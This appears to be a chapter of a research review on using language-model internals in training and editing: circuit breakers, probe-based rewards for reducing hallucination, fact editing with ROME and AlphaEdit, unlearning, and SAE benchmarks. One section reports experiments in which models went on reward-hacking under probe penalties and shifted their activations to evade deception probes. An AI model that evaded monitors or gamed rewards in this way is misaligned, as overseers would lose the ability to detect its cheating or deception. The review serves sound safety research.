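Researchers had trained models through their activations before anyone described emergent misalignment. In 2024 Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, which are meant to stop a model from completing a harmful answer even after a user has gotten it to start one. The training pushes the model's activations away from their original values on harmful answers and keeps them close to those values on harmless text. The first results were impressive, but later testers got harmful answers out of these models far more often than those results suggested.

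Casper and colleagues' latent adversarial training, from the same year, disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well regardless. Orgad and colleagues count it as a training decision that grew out of interpretability, and say it removed backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and improved robustness. Both methods rely on the general discovery that activations carry concepts such as harmfulness in a form that training can act on, and neither requires knowing what a particular feature means.

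### Probes as a reward

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer, and for some goals an accurate score takes a lot of computing. Checking whether a model has invented a fact, for example, may take a stronger model and a web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to replace that check with probes. They work at Goodfire, which sells the approach.

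The model was Google's Gemma-3-12B. The researchers had it write long factual answers, and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the claims on the web. They used the verdicts to train one probe that finds factual claims in Gemma's activations and another that estimates whether a claim is false. When the second probe fires, Gemma has to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two further probes score retractions and corrections, and in training:

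reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma judges legibility and relevance, so the model can't earn a reward with gibberish.

Goodfire's main result is a 58% fall in hallucination for a system that combines the trained model with probes running alongside it, corrections inserted into the text as the model writes, and a choice among 32 candidate corrections each time. The trained model on its own hallucinated 10% less than before. The effect of inserted corrections on what the model wrote next accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves for 13. Gemma without this training, but with the probes and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Goodfire's summary of the work says that a good part of the benefit comes simply from putting corrections into the text. Training through the probes therefore did improve the model, but by much less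 than 58%.

The cost saving is more impressive. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes also beat the obvious cheap alternative, having Gemma grade its own corrections, by nearly 15 percentage points when there were 256 candidates to choose from. The main comparisons leave out another ordinary method, fine-tuning Gemma directly on the corrections that Gemini had already approved.

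The researchers found little damage. The trained model made as many factual claims as before (about 63 per answer), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its other benchmark scores barely changed. These scores are weak evidence, however, because the team's test set-up gave the original Gemma 23.3% on a mathematics test where its published score is 83.8%. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic mistakes it makes would count as successes, although the researchers checked some of the labels by hand.

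### Whether training on a detector ruins it

If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the penalties will stop if the model becomes honest or if it keeps deceiving in a way the probe misses. The second outcome is worse than not training at all, because the model still deceives and the probe no longer detects it. For this reason, some people in AI safety call training on internal signals "the most forbidden technique", and Goodfire has drawn criticism for working on it.

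The best direct evidence for the worry comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let it score well by cheating, and penalised it whenever a probe detected cheating. The model still cheated in most of the ten runs, and the models ended up slightly worse at programming than before training.

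Whether a monitor's errors followed a pattern mattered more than how accurate it was. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that were correct except for random errors in 10% or 30% of cases. These did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate, because random errors contain no pattern for a model to learn. A probe's errors do contain a pattern, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

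They then trained a new probe on examples of cheating from three earlier runs. It suppressed cheating when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. But in the new runs the model's activations shifted, and the probe's scores for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Although the model behaved well, a developer could have relied less on the probe to detect cheating.

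Those who think the objection overblown can point to how reinforcement learning works. In simplified form:

update from an answer = (its reward − average reward) × gradient of the answer's log-probability

The probe affects only the reward, so training never calculates how to change the activations to lower the probe's score, as it would if the gradient ran through the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review posted on the forum LessWrong, takes this argument from Taufeeque and colleagues' *The Obfuscation Atlas*. There is still indirect pressure to evade the probe, because a dishonest answer that happens to escape it earns a reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that training produced honest models when the penalties for triggering the probe and for drifting from the original model were strong enough. These models passed as many tests as models that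 had never had a reason to cheat.

They also found that probes can become unreliable even when they aren't used in training. After ordinary reinforcement learning, general-purpose deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. A fresh probe trained on examples from the task still scored 1.00, so the information was still in the activations, but in a form the old probes could not reliably detect. Relying on an old probe is therefore a problem with or without the forbidden technique, though retraining the probe afterwards may solve it.

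The two studies conflict on whether a probe penalty causes this drift. Taufeeque and colleagues saw no more of it with the penalty than without, whereas Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary penalty is enough to teach a model to shift its activations away from a probe. The difference may depend partly on how easily a model can earn the reward honestly. The LessWrong review uses this to explain why models learned to evade probes in an earlier experiment by Gupta and Jenner. That experiment rewarded the behaviour that the probes detected, so the models had no honest way to earn the reward. With hallucination, a model can earn it honestly by stating what it knows and admitting what it doesn't.

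Goodfire concedes that the naive approach makes the probe unreliable. In *Features as Rewards*, the probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's answers, so changes to the trained model's own activations don't directly affect the reward. After training, the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model. The frozen copy gives only partial protection, because an answer whose wording misled it would still earn a reward. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that more training might change the result. Wong and colleagues made progress with better monitor designs, some of which kept cheating at the level seen before training in two other settings, medical advice and short biographies.

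Goodfire's broader answer is to use some interpretability tools for training and different ones for testing. The LessWrong review similarly recommends that developers keep a measure of alignment that is unrelated to anything they trained on. This is difficult because two probes may have the same blind spots, and researchers don't yet know how closely different detectors are related.

Nanda worries most about schemes that keep retraining the probe as the model learns, because these might produce a model that no probe can read. He also questions whether today's lie detectors are worth protecting, since he knows of none that he trusts. But a developer could still do harm by making better detectors impossible. The experiments so far are too small to settle whether that would happen, and they are less reassuring about deception, the objection's main concern, than about hallucination.

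### Use in released models

Almost all of this work used research copies of models. OpenAI's repaired models were versions of GPT-4o that its researchers had deliberately corrupted, and Goodfire's Gemma was a demonstration. Circuit breakers are a partial exception, because Zou and colleagues published the weights of small open models trained with them. *Conditional misalignment* states that production pipelines do not commonly include steering with persona vectors during training. In February 2026 Nanda wrote that he would be very surprised to see model internals used in training frontier models in the near future, because doing so would complicate highly optimised systems. A commenter replied that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days.

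Inoculation prompting seems closer to everyday use. *Conditional misalignment* cites a 2025 study that found it reduced emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning by 75% to 90% and recommended it for production training.

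## Experiments on editing facts and removing knowledge

Developers may also want to change what a finished model knows, for example to correct an outdated fact or to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining a large model to change one fact is too expensive, so researchers have tried to find where the model stores the fact and rewrite only those weights. Early results were impressive, but the method for locating facts turned out to be poor at identifying where to edit them, and well-run fine-tuning has since outperformed the editing methods. The evidence that localisation helps with removing knowledge is somewhat better.

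### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", OpenAI's GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on this prompt under three conditions:

1. In the clean run, the researchers record all the activations.
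2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activations at one token and one layer, then let the model compute the rest.

They repeat the restoration for each token and layer, and score each location:

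effect of a location = probability of "Seattle" with the restoration − probability without it

If the noise cut the probability to 1% and restoring one location raised it to 40%, that location would score 39 points. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring one location in the middle of the network, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

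Besides attention, each Transformer layer has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. At the last token of the name, the feed-forward blocks had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

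### Writing a new fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to edit a model so that it would place the Space Needle in Paris. They built on Geva and colleagues' view that MLP blocks act as a key-value memory. The first half of the block turns a token's activations into a key, k, and a matrix of weights, W, turns the key into a value. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), has three steps.

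The researchers find the key by averaging the block's keys for "Space Needle" after 50 random openings. They then search for a value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it, while barely changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, they change W so that the key produces the new value. In simplified form:

new W = W + (v − W k) kᵀ ÷ (kᵀ k)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. In a made-up example with two numbers, suppose that W returns every key unchanged, that the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), and that the value for Paris is (0, 2). After the edit, W returns (0, 2) for (1, 0), as intended. It still returns (0, 1) for the key (0, 1), which doesn't overlap with the edited key. But for a partly overlapping key, (0.6, 0.8), it now returns (0, 2) instead of (0.6, 0.8), so the edit could also move another landmark to Paris. ROME's full formula uses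 statistics from Wikipedia text to reduce such interference.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they compiled for this purpose. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The edit should not affect similar subjects, so for those the old answer should remain more probable.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt, % | Reworded prompts, % | Similar subjects intact, % |
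|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME clearly beat both kinds of fine-tuning. The new facts also affected what the model wrote more generally. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. (Human judges found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than that of the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.)

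Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, since it edits only one fact at a time. Their follow-up, MEMIT, solves for many keys and values together and spreads the change over several layers, which allows thousands of edits in one pass. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEMIT handles about 100 times as many edits as other approaches. Both methods edit a fact in one direction only, so changing how a model completes "Tim Cook is CEO of" doesn't change how it completes "The CEO of Apple is".

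### Whether tracing guided the edit

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best on average in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also largest. They took this as evidence that they understood how the model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the match held for individual facts. If it did, editing layer 17 should work better for facts that tracing places in that layer than for facts it places in other layers.

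"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tried editing each fact at nine layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that the editing methods ROME and MEMIT change, but ROME could edit them anyway. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers, it was close to zero.

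The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. These figures may slightly understate the value of tracing, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

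This weakens the claim that understanding guided the edit, but does not refute it entirely. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The formula for the edit also came from the key-value account. But a researcher choosing a layer would do better to try several and keep the best one, which requires no theory of where facts are stored.

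Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence that researchers have found where a fact is stored. Many studies of other behaviours have also used successful edits as evidence of where in the model a behaviour is produced.

Later work mostly agrees. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt about the Eiffel Tower moved the traced location of "Paris" from layer 16 to layer 12 or 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in text differently from GPT. Across layers, the tracing and editing results had a correlation of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. Like the match Meng and colleagues found, even the higher correlation is across layers, so it doesn't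 show that tracing can pick the right layer for a particular fact.

### Facts that should change together

Moving the Space Needle to Paris should also change which country it is in and which language its neighbours speak. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test such consequences. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, for example, the model should also:

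- name Prince as the brother's sibling
- give the brother's profession when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings
- apply the change to "Prince Roger Nelson" and to "the founder of Paisley Park Records"
- keep his real sister, Tyka Nelson, and leave his mother alone.

One study tested three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the target fact but often failed to update its consequences, though larger models did better. The best scores came from a baseline that left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact in the prompt. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) also finds a large gap between edited facts and the facts that follow from them.

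A model may even give the edited answer without having learned the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated versions of the questions, for which the new answer would be wrong. The models still gave the new answer so often that the paper attributes most of editing's apparent success to shortcuts. For example, a model that outputs "Paris" whenever a prompt mentions the Space Needle will pass the usual tests without having learned the edited location.

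### Laboratory and realistic scoring

The usual tests also make it easy for the model to produce the new answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that many tests use teacher forcing, which means supplying the correct earlier words of an answer while the model produces the later ones. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model begins with the wrong name, the test substitutes "Wilhelm" before the model produces the next word. Many tests also stop the model when its answer reaches the length of the correct one, which hides any errors it would have made after that point.

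The researchers collected questions from three standard question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct the models' wrong answers. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. Averaged over three models, the edits scored 95.6% under the laboratory rules but 38.9% when the models had to write their own answers and decide when to stop.

Some of this drop came from models failing to stop, as when one gave the right name and then kept repeating it. The average also combines very different scores. On Llama-2-7B, ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while one method that stores its edits outside the original weights scored 1.2%. A version of fine-tuning scored highest, at 61.1%, so ROME no longer outperformed fine-tuning.

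The results were far worse when the researchers made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. ROME and MEMIT then scored 0.2% or less. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, but it also ruined most of the models' answers to unrelated questions.

### Damage from repeated edits

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already described this collapse. As ROME and MEMIT edits accumulate, a model slowly loses earlier edits and other facts and then fails abruptly. The two-number example suggests that this happens because each edit slightly changes the values for overlapping keys.

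The best-known reply is AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaEdit*. It allows only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of protected keys:

change to W × protected keys = 0

In the example, an edit can protect the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) and still make W return (0, 2) for the Space Needle. But W would then return (0.75, −0.5) for the unprotected key (0, 1), whose output the original edit did not change. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which gives more room for harmless changes, but protecting more keys reduces that room.

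Fang and colleagues estimate the protected keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. After 2,000 successive edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. It kept the right answer for similar subjects in 67.9% of cases, compared with 51.6% with MEMIT and 89.5% before any editing, so AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee didn't protect many of the neighbouring facts.

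Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, however, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only about half the time, no better than guessing. Some recovered by 10,000 edits, though it is unclear why. By then Llama-3-8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and it had become worse at telling which requests to refuse. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers are built differently. Even at 2,000 edits, some models wrote incoherent text, although Suresh and Hariharan couldn't rule out a fault in the published code.

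Other researchers have raised the limit. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to damage to the strongest directions in the weight matrices. It reports that protecting these directions largely preserves a model's general abilities through up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests another method on up to 2 million edits, so collapse may be avoidable. The work by Zhang and colleagues is also a better example of useful analysis than causal tracing, because their fix follows directly from what they found in the weights.

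### Better fine-tuning and retrieval

Researchers had long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline for model editing. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that most of the weakness came from how earlier researchers had run it. Those researchers trained the model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times in small batches. For one version of fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B, this change in the order of training alone raised the success rate on 1,000 edits from 75.3% to 99.7%.

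They also tried fine-tuning 160 different parts of Llama-3-8B, one at a time. Tuning nearly any part could teach the model the new facts, which supports Hase and colleagues' explanation. The choice of part mainly affected how well the edits carried over to reworded questions and how much they harmed other abilities. They used these trials to choose the best location for each model, then made 3,000 edits and scored them realistically. The last two columns give average accuracy on general tests, which was 57.3% for Llama and 44.8% for Mistral before editing.

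| Method | Llama-3-8B, new answers, % | Mistral-7B, new answers, % | Llama-3-8B, general tests, % | Mistral-7B, general tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 24.3 | 25.7 | 18.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 3.3 | 54.7 | 15.1 |
| Fine-tuning in batches | 99.0 | 98.9 | 57.0 | 42.7 |

Fine-tuning also edited 100,000 facts in a model with 72 billion parameters, with a 99.8% success rate, and scores on general tests fell by about two points. It was weaker on CounterFact's reworded prompts, where MEMIT and AlphaEdit did better on some models.

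The comparison favours fine-tuning in one respect, because fine-tuning trains the model on all the facts together and repeatedly. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that editing methods also remain effective after 10,000 edits if all the edits are made in one batch. A developer who receives corrections over several months could apply them together with either approach, so comparing the two on batched edits would be more informative. Based on the current success rates, though, a developer has little reason to choose AlphaEdit over fine-tuning.

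Retrieval stores new facts as text, looks up the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt, without changing the weights. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple version of retrieval with nine methods that change or add weights, and retrieval beat all of them. The table shows results for a series of edits to a version of Llama-8B trained to reason before it answers. The unedited model scores only 15.5% on the unrelated questions, so the same score after editing means no damage.

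| Method | New answer, % | Reworded question, % | Unrelated questions, % | Questions that depend on the new fact, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Retrieval | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Reasoning makes editing harder. An edited model may start with the right word and then reason its way back to the outdated fact, or invent an explanation to reconcile the two. Retrieval slows down every answer, because the model has to look up facts and read longer prompts. Ren and colleagues also tested two forms of fine-tuning, applying the edits one after another, and both fell to 0% on this series. But Yang and colleagues had raised one of the two, AdaLoRA, from 3.8% to 90.5% on Llama-3-8B by changing the order of training, so the comparison doesn't show whether retrieval would beat fine-tuning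 done well.

### Removing knowledge

Researchers use the term unlearning for removing knowledge from a model, such as how to grow a dangerous virus or someone's home address. Retrieval can't do this, so a developer has to change what the model can produce. Suppressing one answer isn't enough, because the knowledge may come back when someone rewords the question or trains the model a little further.

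In 2024 Farrell and colleagues tried using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to remove knowledge from two small Gemma models from Google. They tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Suppressing a single biology feature made the model fail some of the questions, with little effect outside biology. Setting features to zero didn't work, so the researchers set them to negative values. To remove more topics, they had to suppress several features at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of representation misdirection, an existing method. They concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could compete with existing methods.

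The representation misdirection baseline also uses the model's internals. It fine-tunes the model to move its activations on dangerous text toward a random direction while keeping those on harmless text where they were. This doesn't require anyone to work out what any feature means, so Farrell's result is stronger evidence against interpreting features for this purpose than against using activations.

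In 2025 Ashuach and colleagues got better results with CRISP. Farrell's intervention works only while it is running, so anyone with a copy of the weights can switch it off. CRISP makes a permanent change by finding SAE features that are active on the dangerous text but not on similar harmless text, then fine-tuning the model to suppress them. On WMDP questions, it beat earlier unlearning methods while preserving more of the model's general ability and its harmless knowledge of the same field. This is a success for SAEs against strong competition, although the experiments covered only two fairly small models.

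Guo and colleagues' 2024 work on mechanistic unlearning bears most directly on the dispute over localisation. They compared ways of choosing which parts of a model to train when removing or changing facts. Some methods, like causal tracing, choose the parts that most affect the output. Their method chooses the feed-forward blocks that look up facts about a subject, which they identified by studying the intermediate steps of recall. Training only those blocks had fewer side effects than the alternatives, and the changes held up better when the researchers asked about the facts in a different format or tried to teach them to the model again.

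These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured mainly whether an edit changed the answer, which is possible at almost any layer. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old knowledge was still in the model. Localisation seems to matter more for that test, provided that researchers locate the mechanism that retrieves the fact and not just the activations that affect the answer. Guo and colleagues' evidence comes from simple facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and dangerous expertise may not depend on such a distinct retrieval mechanism.

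None of the three studies compares its method with leaving the dangerous text out of the training data. That option is available to a company training its own model but not to someone who downloads a finished one.

### Use in products

All these experiments used research copies of models with public weights, and none of the studies describes a deployed product that relies on weight editing or on unlearning guided by a model's internals. Orgad and colleagues, who count editing among the field's most actionable results, describe such targeted repairs as "not yet fully practical". Companies may have little need for weight editing to correct facts, since they can put new information in the prompt or fine-tune on many corrections at once. Unlearning has a better chance of adoption, especially for models with public weights, because users can remove any filter the developer adds.

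## Benchmark comparisons with prompting, fine-tuning and simple probes

Fine-tuning did better than model editing once researchers implemented it properly. Since 2025, benchmarks covering hundreds of concepts or datasets have also compared steering and SAEs with baselines such as prompting, fine-tuning and simple probes. Prompting usually works best when someone can describe the desired behavior in words. SAEs, which much of the field's effort had gone into, have mostly done worse than simpler methods that use the same activations. Later work has narrowed the gap, largely by choosing features more carefully or training the steering method on examples.

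### An early success for steering

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) started from the idea that a model's activations sometimes contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. They tested Meta's LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Probes on the model's activations recognised true answers about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave them.

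To close the gap, they trained a probe on the output of each attention head and picked the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. For each of these heads, they computed a steering direction in the usual way, from true and false answers. They then shifted the head's output at every token the model wrote:

new output = old output + 15 × σ × direction

Here σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction. The shift is the same at every token, so it adds almost no computation.

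A model can avoid saying anything false by replying "I have no comment" to everything, so the main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative. This score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and rose from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, a similar model. On LLaMA-7B, the same directions also slightly improved accuracy on three other sets of questions, including MMLU, where it rose from 35.7% to 40.2%.

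However, the models became worse at predicting ordinary web text. The reported losses correspond to a rise in perplexity from about 13 to 19 for Alpaca and from about 14 to 29 for Vicuna. Stronger steering also made the model decline to comment more often.

Li and colleagues compared their steering method with fine-tuning and prompting on LLaMA-7B, giving each method 5% of the questions to learn from. The unmodified model scored 30.5%, fine-tuning 36.1%, steering 43.5%, and a prompt containing example questions and answers 49.5%. The steered and prompted models gave true answers about equally often (49%), but the steered model's answers were less informative. Combining steering with the prompt raised the score to 51.4%, about two points above the prompt alone. The paper's best-known result, that steering doubled Alpaca's score, was not compared with a prompt of this kind.

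### AxBench

Most early tests of steering covered only a few behaviours and methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of how well methods detect a concept in a text and steer a model to include it in an answer. (Potts, who defends interpretability against its critics, is a co-author.) The benchmark covers two layers in each of two Google Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, it uses 500 concepts drawn from the published labels of an SAE's features.

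For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training answers that include it, and the researchers added 72 that don't. The detection test also includes texts that use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about apple trees, this might be a text about Apple's phones. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

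In the steering test, the model answers everyday instructions while a method pushes it to bring in the concept. GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer marked 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three marks makes the score 0, so a method can't win by making the model repeat "apple" over and over. The researchers test each steering method at 14 strengths on five instructions per concept, then score the best strength on five other instructions.

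The competing methods include several kinds of fine-tuning. LoRA trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. "Difference of averages" is the usual way to compute a steering direction. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and that instruction goes before the user's request. The steering columns show scores averaged over the two layers tested in each model.

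| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting was the best method for steering, and its lead was much larger on the bigger model. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but bigger models are generally better at following instructions, which helps prompting, while steering with a fixed direction gets no similar benefit. Simple methods that read activations were the best at detecting concepts, slightly better than asking a language model whether the concept was present.

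Methods that were good at detecting a concept were not necessarily good at steering the model to produce it. The linear probe was among the best detectors but almost the worst at steering. With SAEs, using the training examples to pick a better feature for each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

The test has weaknesses. A word-counting method that uses no language model scored 0.914 at detection, so much of that task needs little understanding. The concepts came from automatic labels for SAE features, and these labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' poor performance. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with that feature will fail the test even if its effect on the model is consistent.

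### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

SAEs seemed more likely to help with probing when training examples were scarce or the test data differed from the training data. An ordinary linear probe uses thousands of numbers and can fit accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to do this.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with five standard kinds of classifier applied directly to the activations.

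Anyone who tries enough SAEs on 113 datasets will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, then measured its performance on new data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. With few examples or imbalanced classes, adding them brought no average gain. Corrupting some of the labels made validation data unreliable, so in that setting they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

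They also trained probes on eight datasets and tested them on altered versions, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probes often did worse on these than ordinary probes, partly because they included irrelevant features. The probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for scientific equipment, and removing such features improved its score on the altered data by 0.024.

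*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that Kantamneni's team was repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once the team found a strong baseline. One case involved concepts spread over a whole text. A team at Anthropic had found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when it took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni's team found that a probe that uses attention to combine the tokens does about as well without an SAE.

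Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a task directly relevant to safety. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the probes on prompts from other datasets, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. They also included harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a harmful text.

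The ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts, measured on the same scale as AxBench's detection test. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could fit the training data, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem is that an SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or that the SAE may have failed to learn the relevant ones. They had expected a good SAE to generalise better than a linear probe, but after the experiment they were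 unsure whether even a perfect SAE would.

The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the training data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed such differences, which also helped the linear probe. But Kantamneni's team had found similar flaws by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe, so this use may not require an SAE either.

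These results led DeepMind's team to put less work into SAEs. The results are much less discouraging for probes, which also use a model's internals. The linear probe's near-perfect score suggests that simple classifiers on activations could detect dangerous requests with little compute, although the experiment didn't compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text.

### Choosing better features

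*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes much of SAEs' poor result on AxBench to the choice of features. Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it, but a feature that responds to a word doesn't necessarily make the model say it. In one example, a feature active on the word "primary" had no visible effect at moderate steering strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. Another feature raised the probability of "hair", and at the right strength the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

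To tell the two kinds apart, they amplified each feature while the model read a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and checked whether the words associated with the feature became more likely. This takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept. They then dropped the features that had little effect and steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma with the rest.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
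|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad's rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, after selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

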